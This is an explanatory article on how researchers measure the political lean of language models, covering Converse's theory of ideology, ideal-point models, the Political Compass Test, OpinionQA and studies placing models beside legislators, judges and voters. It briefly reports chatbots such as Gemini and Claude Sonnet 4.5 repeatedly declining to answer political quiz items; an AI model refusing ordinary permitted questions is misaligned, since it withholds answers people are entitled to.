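# Measuring the political ideology of language models and reward models

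## What political ideology is and how political scientists measure it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, one fragment at a time, after training on a very large body of text. People ask these programs about taxes, abortion and elections, and since the early 2020s researchers have tried to measure whether the answers lean to the political left or right. Their methods come mostly from political science, where researchers have spent decades placing voters, legislators and judges on ideological scales. Many of these studies report that language models fall between the centre and the moderate left. Whether such a score means the same thing for a program as for a person depends on what the scales measure in people.

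To build a language model, developers first train a base model, which only predicts how a text continues, and then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a separate model that gives any text a single score as a stand-in for human preference. Researchers have found that some reward models trained only to score true statements above false ones also came to favour left-leaning statements, which raises the question of how truth and politics are related.

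### Ideology as constraint

Political scientists usually use "ideology" in a less specific sense than the everyday one of a named doctrine such as socialism. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell, Philip Converse and two colleagues treated it as a set of political ideas that fit together and stay stable over time. Converse made the idea measurable in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He argued that opinions form a system when they show "constraint", which he defined as how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions after learning one of them. For example, an American of the 1950s who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, probably also opposed federal aid to schools and a steeply progressive income tax. The word "conservative" is informative about a person only if such predictions are right much more often than chance.

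Logic accounts for only a small part of the constraint, and most of it has social origins. Nobody can coherently want higher public spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit together, yet Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener on tax cuts. A few people assemble positions into packages, and everyone else learns which positions go together. These packages can therefore change. The American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right when Converse was writing, but about eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

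Converse also described a dynamic kind of constraint, in which a change in one opinion forces changes in others. There is little evidence for this. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran experiments that shifted people's opinions on one issue and checked whether their opinions on related issues also changed. They found little or no change, even among political elites whose opinions were already closely aligned across issues. So a person can have a measurable ideology without holding a general principle from which their separate opinions follow.

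This makes the concept easier to apply to machines. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count a language model as having an ideology if repeated questioning produces a fairly stable pattern of positions that can be placed in the same space as human ones. They make no claim about the model's beliefs, and point out that political scientists likewise study senators through their votes, without observing their convictions. They also avoid the phrase "political bias", because a bias is a departure from neutrality and there is no agreed definition of political neutrality. A political lean is a more modest notion, meaning the direction in which a score departs from a stated reference point.

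### How many people have one

Converse's best-known result is that most voters do not think in ideological terms. In 1956 interviewers let a national sample of Americans talk freely about the parties and candidates. Only about 2.5 percent relied on an abstract standard such as the liberal-conservative scale, and another 9 percent mentioned one but made little use of it. The largest share, 42 percent, talked about what the parties would do for groups such as farmers or workers. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he firmly favoured leaving electric power and housing to private business.

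People may have organised political views but lack the vocabulary to describe them. To test this, Converse measured how strongly answers to specific policy questions went together, using a coefficient that is zero when two answers are unrelated and one when they are perfectly associated. The average coefficient between domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and 0.23 among the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.25 and 0.11, respectively.

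The public's answers were also unstable. When interviewers put the same question to the same people two years later, about thirteen in twenty came down on the same side as before, compared with the ten expected from random answers. If a fraction *s* of people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, the share who repeat themselves is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so thirteen in twenty implies that *s* is only 0.3. Converse found that a model of this kind fitted one question almost perfectly. The question was whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and power, and it was the most classically ideological one in the set.

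The main reply, from Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) in *The Strength of Issues*, is that much of the apparent incoherence is measurement error in single survey questions, which shrinks when researchers average many questions on the same broad area. Measurement error surely explains some of the incoherence, but how much remains in dispute. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, sorted 285,485 American survey respondents into three types according to their answers. They estimated that a single left-right dimension describes the views of 72.8 percent of respondents well, that another 20.7 percent hold genuine views that do not fit it, and that 6.5 percent answer more or less at random.

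Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, showed that this method overstates how many people fall on the left-right dimension. It allows those people to sit anywhere along a line, but requires everyone with genuine off-dimension views to share a single profile of answers. More people will fall near a line than near a point, whatever their politics. A voter who is left-wing on economics and right-wing on religion may be classified as a centrist because the single off-dimension profile already describes the opposite mixture. The 72.8 percent is better read as an upper bound. Coppock and Green cite a much lower estimate, from Freeder, Lenz and Turney, that 20 to 40 percent of Americans have constrained opinions.

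A score in the middle of the scale can come from someone with moderate views on every issue, someone with strong views that cancel out, or someone who was not paying attention. The average alone does not show which kind of respondent produced it.

### One dimension or two

Researchers use one dimension because it works surprisingly well, at least for professional politicians. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) fitted a one-dimensional model to the US House of Representatives of 1999–2000 and classified 89.9 percent of individual votes correctly. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (Gerrish and Blei, 2012) got 98 percent for the House of 2009–2010. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because most of the votes on a bill that nearly everybody supports are easy to predict.

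Gerrish and Blei's one-dimensional model correctly predicted only 80.0 percent of the votes of Ron Paul, a Republican from Texas who consistently opposed American military involvement abroad. It gave Paul a muted position on its single line because it could not represent his distinctive views on particular issues.

Ordinary voters' views fit a single left-right line less often, so researchers usually add a second dimension. One axis then covers economic questions such as tax and public ownership, and the other covers cultural ones such as abortion, immigration and religion. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) measures language models on both axes, citing evidence that two dimensions describe the American public better than one. Fowler and colleagues also found that fewer people failed to fit their scale once they allowed a second dimension.

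Neither version fits every country and period. In the US Congress of the mid-twentieth century, southern Democrats often voted with their party on economic matters but against its northern wing on civil rights, so race needed a separate dimension. In parts of post-communist Europe, voters who want the state to protect jobs and pensions often hold traditional views on family and religion, whereas in the United States economic and cultural conservatism tend to go together. The word "liberal" also refers to the left in the United States but to supporters of free markets in much of Europe. Anyone who gives a language model a single left-right score is therefore relying on what left and right mean in a particular country and period, whether or not they say so.

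### The instruments

An instrument is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and each question, statement or bill in it is an item. The shortest instrument has one item, in which survey researchers ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right or from liberal to conservative. This is easy to ask and lets people describe their own ideology, but it assumes that they all understand the words in the same way. In the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, 22.9 percent of respondents chose the middle of the scale and another 17.1 percent said they had not thought much about it. In 1960, Converse's team asked people what the terms meant, and 37 percent of the sample could give no meaning for them. Many of the others thought the difference was about spending or saving money.

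Issue surveys ask people about policies rather than ideological labels. The Cooperative Election Study asks tens of thousands of people in the United States dozens of policy questions, and the World Values Survey asks about social and political values in many countries. Fowler and colleagues found that they needed at least 20 policy questions per person for reliable estimates. The results also depend on which questions a survey includes. For example, a centrist might oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and cutting it to $5. This person would look conservative if the survey asked only about the increase, and liberal if it asked only about the cut.

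Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, are websites that offer issue surveys to the public. Before an election, users agree or disagree with a few dozen statements and see how closely their answers match those of the parties. They see their distance from each party rather than a position on a left-right scale, although some sites also draw a map. The comparison depends on which parties are standing and which disputes the designers chose to include.

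Researchers often measure the ideology of parties by asking experts. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists who study a given European country place its parties on separate numerical scales for economic and cultural questions. Experts can place even small parties that have rarely voted in a parliament. But they may rate a party by its reputation, and an expert in Stockholm and one in Warsaw may have different ideas of where the centre is.

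Legislators provide better evidence of their ideology, because they vote on hundreds of bills in recorded votes, called roll calls. In the 1980s Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a method for estimating the positions of members of Congress from their roll calls. It uses only who voted with whom, and ignores party labels and the content of the bills.

### The ideal-point model

NOMINATE belongs to a family of methods that estimate an ideal point for each actor: the position on the ideological dimension that the actor would most like policy to occupy. The simplest member of the family says that the probability of a yes vote is

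P(yes) = logistic(b(θ − c)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the actor's ideal point, and c is the item's cut point, the position at which an actor is equally likely to vote yes or no. The discrimination, b, measures how sharply the item divides actors on either side of the cut point, and its sign indicates which side tends to vote yes.

Suppose a bill has b = 2 and c = 0, and higher numbers mean further right. An actor at −0.5 has b(θ − c) = −1 and votes yes with probability 0.27, while an actor at +0.5 votes yes with probability 0.73. If b were only 0.2, the probabilities would be 0.48 and 0.52, and the vote would provide almost no information about ideology. If b stayed at 2 but the cut point moved to +1, both actors would be to the left of it and would probably vote no, with their probabilities of voting yes falling to 0.05 and 0.27.

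Clinton and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model of voting, in which each bill offers a choice between two points on the dimension, the policy if it passes and the policy if it fails. A legislator prefers the nearer policy, with some random error, and the utility of a policy falls with the square of its distance from the legislator's ideal point. Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the square of the ideal point and leaves an expression linear in θ. The cut point is the midpoint between the two policies, and the discrimination grows with the gap between them. Policies at +0.5 and −0.5, with errors of standard size, give the bill in the example. NOMINATE differs mainly in its utility curve, which flattens out at long distances, so a legislator very far from both policies is nearly indifferent between them.

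Educational testers use the same equation, which they call the two-parameter item-response model, with θ as a student's ability and c as the difficulty of a question. The method transfers easily from roll calls to surveys, and from surveys to language models, because it requires only a table with actors in the rows, items in the columns and a yes or no in each cell.

The researcher can't observe θ, b or c, and has to estimate them all together from that table. For the 100 senators and 534 contested roll calls of the 1997–98 Senate, this means estimating 1,168 unknown numbers. The researcher also has to decide how to treat blank cells. Clinton and Jackman (2009) treat abstentions as missing at random, which assumes that a failure to vote reveals nothing further about the legislator's position. This assumption is more plausible for a senator who missed a flight than for a language model that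 declines to answer questions about abortion, since the refusal may itself be related to the model's position.

The table doesn't determine where zero is, how long a unit is or which end is the left, so the researcher must set these by convention. Adding 10 to every ideal point and every cut point leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Reversing the signs of θ, b and c together also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it swaps left and right. Clinton and colleagues suggest either fixing the positions of two well-known senators, with the liberal Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1, or setting the average ideal point to zero and the standard deviation to one. Under the second convention, zero is the average position of that chamber's members, which isn't necessarily politically neutral.

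Political scientists can also estimate ideology from text. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, estimated positions for US senators from the words in their speeches, without using votes or party labels. The results correlated closely with positions based on votes, so word choice can carry ideological information, at least among politicians.

### Reliability, validity and invariance

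An instrument is reliable if it gives the same measurement when someone repeats it or trivially rewords it. Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents among the usual causes of error. Averaging more items improves reliability a great deal. If single items on one topic correlate at only 0.3 with each other, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.8 by the standard formula. Reliability also depends on who is answering. Converse noticed that the same question could be perfectly reliable for people with a settled opinion and useless for people without one.

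Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is named after. If most of the right-wing answers on a quiz are "agree", the score will partly measure the tendency to agree with statements, even though it may be very reliable.

Measurement invariance holds when an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. It can fail even between groups from the same country in the same year. In 1958, congressional candidates who supported federal aid to education also tended to support an active role abroad, since both were liberal positions. Among the public, the two views were slightly negatively correlated. An analyst who used the candidates' scoring key for voters would have scored some of their answers in the wrong direction.

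## Giving political questionnaires to language models

To give a language model a questionnaire, a researcher pastes an item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and records the answer. The model usually gets each item on its own, with no record of its previous answers and an instruction to choose from a fixed list, whereas a person filling in a survey sees the earlier questions and can skip one. Faulborn and colleagues paid only $54 for about 16,000 answers from two OpenAI models. But the researcher has to make several decisions that a survey of people doesn't require, and these can affect the score.

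### Getting an answer

Chatbots often decline political questions, so researchers look for a prompt that gets a reply. Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, a website that gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. Its prompt presents a statement, tells the model to choose only from four options ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and invites two to five sentences of justification. Lott tried many wordings before finding one that every chatbot would answer. If a chatbot still refuses, the site asks up to ten times and then uses the last answer the chatbot gave, which may be from an earlier day.

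Some models refuse even when the prompt forces a choice. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave a Swiss voting advice questionnaire to 72 models, dropped six because of refusals or missing answers, and filled the remaining gaps with a neutral value. This pulls a score towards the middle, so a model that refuses only the most controversial questions will look more moderate than its other answers suggest. Barmettler, however, got the same overall result with other fill-in values.

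The researcher also has to decide how to read the answer. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software then picks one. If the prompt labels the options A to D, the researcher can read the probabilities of the four letters directly. Suppose they are 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, with the other 0.10 spread over all other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9, gives an answer distribution of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

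When a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, it picks the most probable token, so the answer hardly changes between runs, and repeating the question doesn't reveal whether that token's probability was 0.4 or 0.99. Barmettler used a temperature of zero. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 0.7 and gave each quiz to each model ten times, clearing the conversation between runs.

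A third method lets the model write freely and uses a second model to classify whether the text agrees with the statement. This is closer to how people use chatbots, though it adds the second model's mistakes to the measurement.

### The Political Compass Test

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test (PCT), which the political journalist Wayne Brittenden launched as a website in December 2000. The test did not come from academic research, though The Political Compass credits Wilhelm Reich, Hans Eysenck and Theodor Adorno, who all wrote about the psychology of authoritarian politics. It presents the test as applicable to "all democracies". The test's premise is that left and right describe only economics, so a second scale has to cover how much authority people accept in social life.

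A respondent answers each of 62 statements with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site then returns an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 and +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis. "Libertarian" here means opposed to authority and doesn't imply support for free markets, so a respondent can be on the "libertarian left", with two negative coordinates.

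Faulborn and colleagues object that the site has published little about how its statements were developed or whom they were tested on. Some statements use loaded wording, and one says that astrology accurately explains many things, which has no obvious political content. The site also doesn't publish its scoring rule, so researchers who want an official score have to submit answers through the website, as Sakhawat and colleagues did with automated software.

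In September 2026, a team reconstructed the rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, completed the test 372 times with random answers, submitted the forms and recorded the coordinates. They modelled each coordinate as a sum in which every answer adds a fixed number of points:

coordinate = constant + Σᵢ wᵢ(answer to item i)

They estimated the weights, w, from 322 of the forms and used them to predict the scores on the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale 20 points long, so the official rule is almost certainly a simple sum of this kind.

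Of the 62 items, 18 affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining item, on whether a free market requires restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. The team checked this by hand on the website and found that all four answers gave the same coordinates. An earlier reconstruction by Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same split, with 17 economic and 45 social items.

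On average, changing the answer to an economic item from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points, while the same change to a social item shifts the social coordinate by 0.47 points. These shifts are roughly the 20 points of each axis divided by its number of items, which is 18 for the economic axis and 43 for the social axis. A model that reverses three economic answers can therefore move by more than three points, but it would have to reverse about seven social answers to move as far on the social axis. The economic coordinate is also noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when a respondent answers at random, compared with 1.2 for the social coordinate.

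Random answers average out at the centre of the chart. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting a score near the centre as centrism, especially for small models, which may be responding to the format of the question more than to its content. A model that always picks the first option would also average out at the centre if the researcher varied the order of the options. A model that agrees with every statement may score away from the centre, because the test assigns political meanings to agreement with its statements.

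Scores can also depend on how the researcher uses the probabilities. Debevc and colleagues use all four, so an item on which a model is nearly undecided gets a nearly neutral score. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) averages the probabilities over two orders of the options, keeps only the most likely answer to each item and submits the 62 answers to the official site. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored −8.38 on the economic axis and −8.10 on the social one, close to the corner of the chart. Keeping only the most likely answer may have contributed to these extreme scores, since a probability of 0.51 for "agree" then counts as much as one of 0.99.

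### Early results with ChatGPT

Researchers began giving political tests to ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave it the Political Compass Test and statements from voting advice applications, and described its answers as pro-environmental and left-libertarian. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, Rozado (2023) gave it 15 political orientation tests and found that nearly all of them placed it left of centre. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tested 24 models and found the same lean in those trained to hold conversations.

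In *More Human Than Human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) added a comparison that didn't assume the centre of the Political Compass Test was neutral. They gave ChatGPT the test's statements 100 times in random order, then asked it to answer as a supporter of one party or another. Its ordinary answers were closer to the ones it gave as a Democrat than as a Republican, and they found similar results for Brazil and Britain. The comparison depends on how accurately ChatGPT imitated each side's supporters. OpenAI has replaced the models in these studies several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

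### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared language models' answers with those of real survey respondents. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects ranging from guns to personal relationships. Pew had put these questions to thousands of Americans, so the dataset also includes the distribution of answers to each question for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

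For each question they read the model's probabilities for the lettered options, set the refusal option aside and rescaled the others to add up to one. They then measured how far this distribution was from a human one, using the Wasserstein distance, *W*. One can picture each distribution as piles of earth on a row of numbered squares. *W* is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the number of squares it crosses. With *N* options, the furthest anything can move is *N* − 1 squares, so the alignment on one question is

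alignment = 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1),

and a model's score for a group is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means identical distributions.

The distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". A measure based only on whether the answers matched would give both models the same score. When the last option is something like "neither", Santurkar and colleagues give it the average position of the other options.

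Suppose the public splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four options and a model always picks the first. Turning the public's distribution into the model's means moving 0.3 by one step, 0.2 by two and 0.1 by three, so *W* = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, even though the model always gives the most popular answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over the options would score higher, with a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83, although its answers contain no information about the question.

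This matters for the main comparison, between base models and those that had gone through post-training. The study covered nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all of them now obsolete. Four of them show the pattern:

| Survey group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, post-trained) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
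| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Both base models were closest to moderates. OpenAI's post-trained model was closest to liberals. Its score was 0.038 higher for liberals than for conservatives, compared with a difference of 0.001 for davinci, OpenAI's base model. AI21's post-trained model was still closest to moderates, but it had also shifted slightly towards liberals.

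The OpenAI model's alignment was lower with every group, including liberals, probably in large part because it typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. This lowers the score whatever the model's politics. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions until they represented each group's most common answer, the model came close to the typical views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 percent, which is more uniform than real Democrats are. Comparing groups within one column therefore gives better evidence of a political lean than the drop from one column to the next.

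Every model's answers were also further from the national distribution than those of any of the 60 groups. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Every model poorly represented some groups, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

OpenAI's post-trained models also matched well-educated people with high incomes. These people resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier model, many of whom were young and had degrees, according to OpenAI. The data and raters behind the commercial models weren't public, so Santurkar and colleagues didn't conclude that the raters caused the lean.

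A model's closest group also varied by topic. Even text-davinci-003 was nearest to conservatives on religion. No model's closest group overall was also its closest group on more than 62.2% of topics, which is weak evidence of the constraint that Converse looked for in voters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group modestly improved its match with most groups but didn't remove the differences between groups.

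OpinionQA covers only American opinion and multiple-choice questions, though its method works with any survey whose responses are public. Researchers have since adapted it to reward models.

### Survey items of known quality

OpinionQA shows which people a model resembles, but it doesn't give the model a left-right score. Faulborn and colleagues built such a score and tried to avoid the weaknesses of the PCT. They combined the PCT's statements with political ones from a joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, for a total of 89 statements. The questionnaire's developers had documented and tested its questions. Two of the researchers on Faulborn's team labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural.

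They asked GPT-4 to reword each statement and to write a version from the opposite political side. They then combined the three versions with ten openings, such as a request for an opinion or no introduction, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times on 11 models, which gave 88,110 answers. Most answers were free text, and a classifier they trained on hand-labelled examples sorted these into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They discarded the answers the classifier was unsure about, roughly a third of the data.

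For the statements on one side, *d*, let *A*, *D* and *N* be the number of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. The score, which Faulborn and colleagues call political bias, comes from three steps:

P(agree, *d*) = *A*/(*A* + *D* + *N*), and likewise P(disagree, *d*) = *D*/(*A* + *D* + *N*)

Bias(*d*) = P(agree, *d*) − P(disagree, *d*)

Total bias = (Bias(right) − Bias(left))/2

The total runs from −1, for a model that agrees with every left-wing statement and disagrees with every right-wing one, to +1 for the reverse. If a model agrees with 70 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, Bias(left) is 0.5. If it also agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent, Bias(right) is −0.3, and the total is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides, so its total is zero. This keeps a tendency to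 agree from being mistaken for ideology, but that model gets the same total as one that is neutral about everything.

None of the 11 models clearly leaned right. Base models scored around zero, with wide margins of error because many of their answers were unusable. In all three families of openly available models, the versions trained to follow instructions scored further left than the base versions. GPT-4 was near the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. Even the most left-leaning models were only around the middle of the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, which explains the word "little" in the paper's title. Some models' scores, particularly those of base models, changed considerably with the opening words of the prompt.

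The PCT statements put several models further left than the World Values Survey statements did. The difference was clear for GPT-3.5 overall, and it also appeared on cultural issues for a Llama 2 model and two Mistral models. The two sets produced similar rankings of the models. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.71 for economic issues and 0.6 for cultural ones, so both sets would put a random pair of models in the same order about 86 percent of the time on economics and 80 percent on culture.

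Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the PCT exaggerates the lean of certain models. The wording of some PCT statements makes this plausible, but the two sets of statements also cover different issues, so a model can be further left on one than on the other without either score being wrong. For example, many voters believe both that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. GPT-3.5 agreed with both statements. Agreeing with the first, which is from the PCT, counts as a right-wing answer, while agreeing with the second, from the World Values Survey, counts as a left-wing one.

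### Results for newer models

Most models still score on the left on political questionnaires. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the PCT and two similar online quizzes to 26 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. They report that 96.3 percent fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the PCT and none on the economic right. Differences between models accounted for about 90 percent or more of the variation in scores, and chance differences between runs accounted for little. This breakdown is for one fixed prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the wording.

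Academic survey questions produce similar results. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on questions like those in the American National Election Studies and Pew's polls, and most came out centre-left or left. Barmettler used 67 questions from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, which 184 members of the lower house of parliament had also answered. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member. Agreement between leading models from different families was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent between politicians from the same party. The same models looked more centrist when Barmettler had them vote on real Swiss referendums.

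Studies agree less on whether the type of developer matters. Barmettler found no significant difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were about two points more culturally progressive than open ones on one of their quizzes. Their significance test appears to count each model's ten runs as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the gap is large. The two studies may not conflict, since Barmettler didn't compare the models on cultural questions separately.

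The main exception is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* found Grok 3 closer to the centre than other models on the average of four tests. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test of how Grok's answers to an ideology survey changed as xAI updated the model. By July 2025 the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left.

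A July 2026 test shows why repeated runs matter. Unslop.run, a small company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text, gave the PCT to 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude Fable and Grok 4.5. Each model took the standard test 30 times and a version with reversed statements another 30 times. According to *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), 15 models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, and their scores typically varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points between runs. Grok 4.5 was consistent within each run, but it supported free markets in half its runs and took left-wing economic positions in the other half. Its average economic score, slightly left of centre, hid this split. Unslop.run's author warned that the test lacked full scientific rigour. He also asked the models to place themselves, and 15 of the 16 chose positions closer to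 the economic centre than their test scores.

Newer models aren't steadily approaching the centre either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, reports that in Tracking AI's 2026 results, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all the models on both axes, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. When Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models, six had moved in each direction.

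The sharpest split between companies appears when models are asked directly whom to vote for. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo put that question to Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, Grok named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97 percent. Both models searched the web before answering, and Grok's results often included conservative voter guides, so the choices may partly reflect what the searches returned. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the answers don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

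## Placing models on the same scale as legislators, judges and voters

A political quiz places a language model on axes that the quiz's designers chose. The ideal-point model needs only a table of yes and no votes, so a researcher can instead ask a language model how it would vote on real bills, add its answers to the legislators' table as an extra row, and estimate the positions of the language model and the legislators together.

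### From votes to coordinates

In the 2026 revision of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models on the same scale as members of the US Congress. They collected 1,221 floor votes on legislation since January 2007, with the recorded votes of 1,327 senators and representatives. They left out committee and procedural votes, which are hard to explain in a short prompt. They then gave 43 language models a description of each bill, told them to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, and asked for "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain".

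Many cells in the combined table are blank because few members served for the whole period. W-NOMINATE, a version of Poole and Rosenthal's method, estimates the positions of actors and bills that make the recorded votes most probable. Legislators outnumber models by about thirty to one, so their votes largely determine where the bills' cut points fall. A model's answers then determine its position relative to those cut points.

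Suppose three bills have a discrimination of 2 and cut points at −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and a model votes yes on the first and no on the other two. Under the logistic formula for ideal points, the probability of all three votes is 0.23 if the model's ideal point is −1, 0.33 if it is −0.4 and 0.27 if it is 0. The best estimate is about −0.4, where that probability is highest.

Suppose another model votes yes only on the bill at +0.5. Its estimate is also −0.4, because the estimate depends only on the number of yes votes when all bills have the same discrimination. But this pattern has a probability of only 0.04, since an actor at −0.4 is more likely to support the bill at −0.5. The two models get the same coordinate, although only the first votes in a left-right order. A model that voted at random on every bill that divided the parties would also land between the parties.

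### Congress, the Supreme Court and the electorate

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with judges and voters. They told the language models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and decide 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. Individual votes from 16 justices were available for 1,444 of these cases. The researchers used a one-dimensional item-response model to place the language models and justices on the same scale, and set its direction using the conservative Antonin Scalia and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

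The comparison with voters used 46 policy questions that the Cooperative Election Study had put to about 60,000 Americans in 2022. The models were told to pretend to be a US voter. Principal component analysis then combined the answers into a single score, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. This score accounted for 32 percent of the variation.

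| Comparison group | Where the models fall | Most liberal models | Most conservative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Mostly between the parties | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 |
| Supreme Court justices | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini |
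| Voters | All on the Democratic side | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE |

The models look much further left when compared with voters than with members of Congress. On the voters' scale, self-described strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The four most liberal models were to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models were still to the left of the average woman in the survey, and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

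The order of the models also changes from one exercise to another. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models when it plays a legislator or a judge, and among the most liberal when it plays a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal as a legislator and the most conservative as a voter. These reversals would be surprising if all three exercises measured a single underlying position for each model.

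Some of the extreme placements are probably noise. When the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, Llama 3.2 1B's votes on bills were no more consistent than chance, so its place at the liberal end of Congress means little. GLM 5 Turbo gave usable answers to fewer than a fifth of the survey questions when they reworded the prompt.

The models' apparent moderation on congressional votes may also be partly noise. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each model's vote as +1 if it matched most Republicans and −1 if it matched most Democrats, then calculated the variance, which is 1 for an even split. It was typically 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases. They suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. The conservative side is much easier to identify in a survey question about banning assault rifles.

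The choice of bills also matters. *Semantic Scaling* (2024), which uses language models to estimate ideal points, draws on research showing that party leaders control which bills reach the floor. The bills in the table are therefore those that the majority party wanted to vote on or allowed to come to a vote, and they may not cover the issues on which a model would look most partisan.

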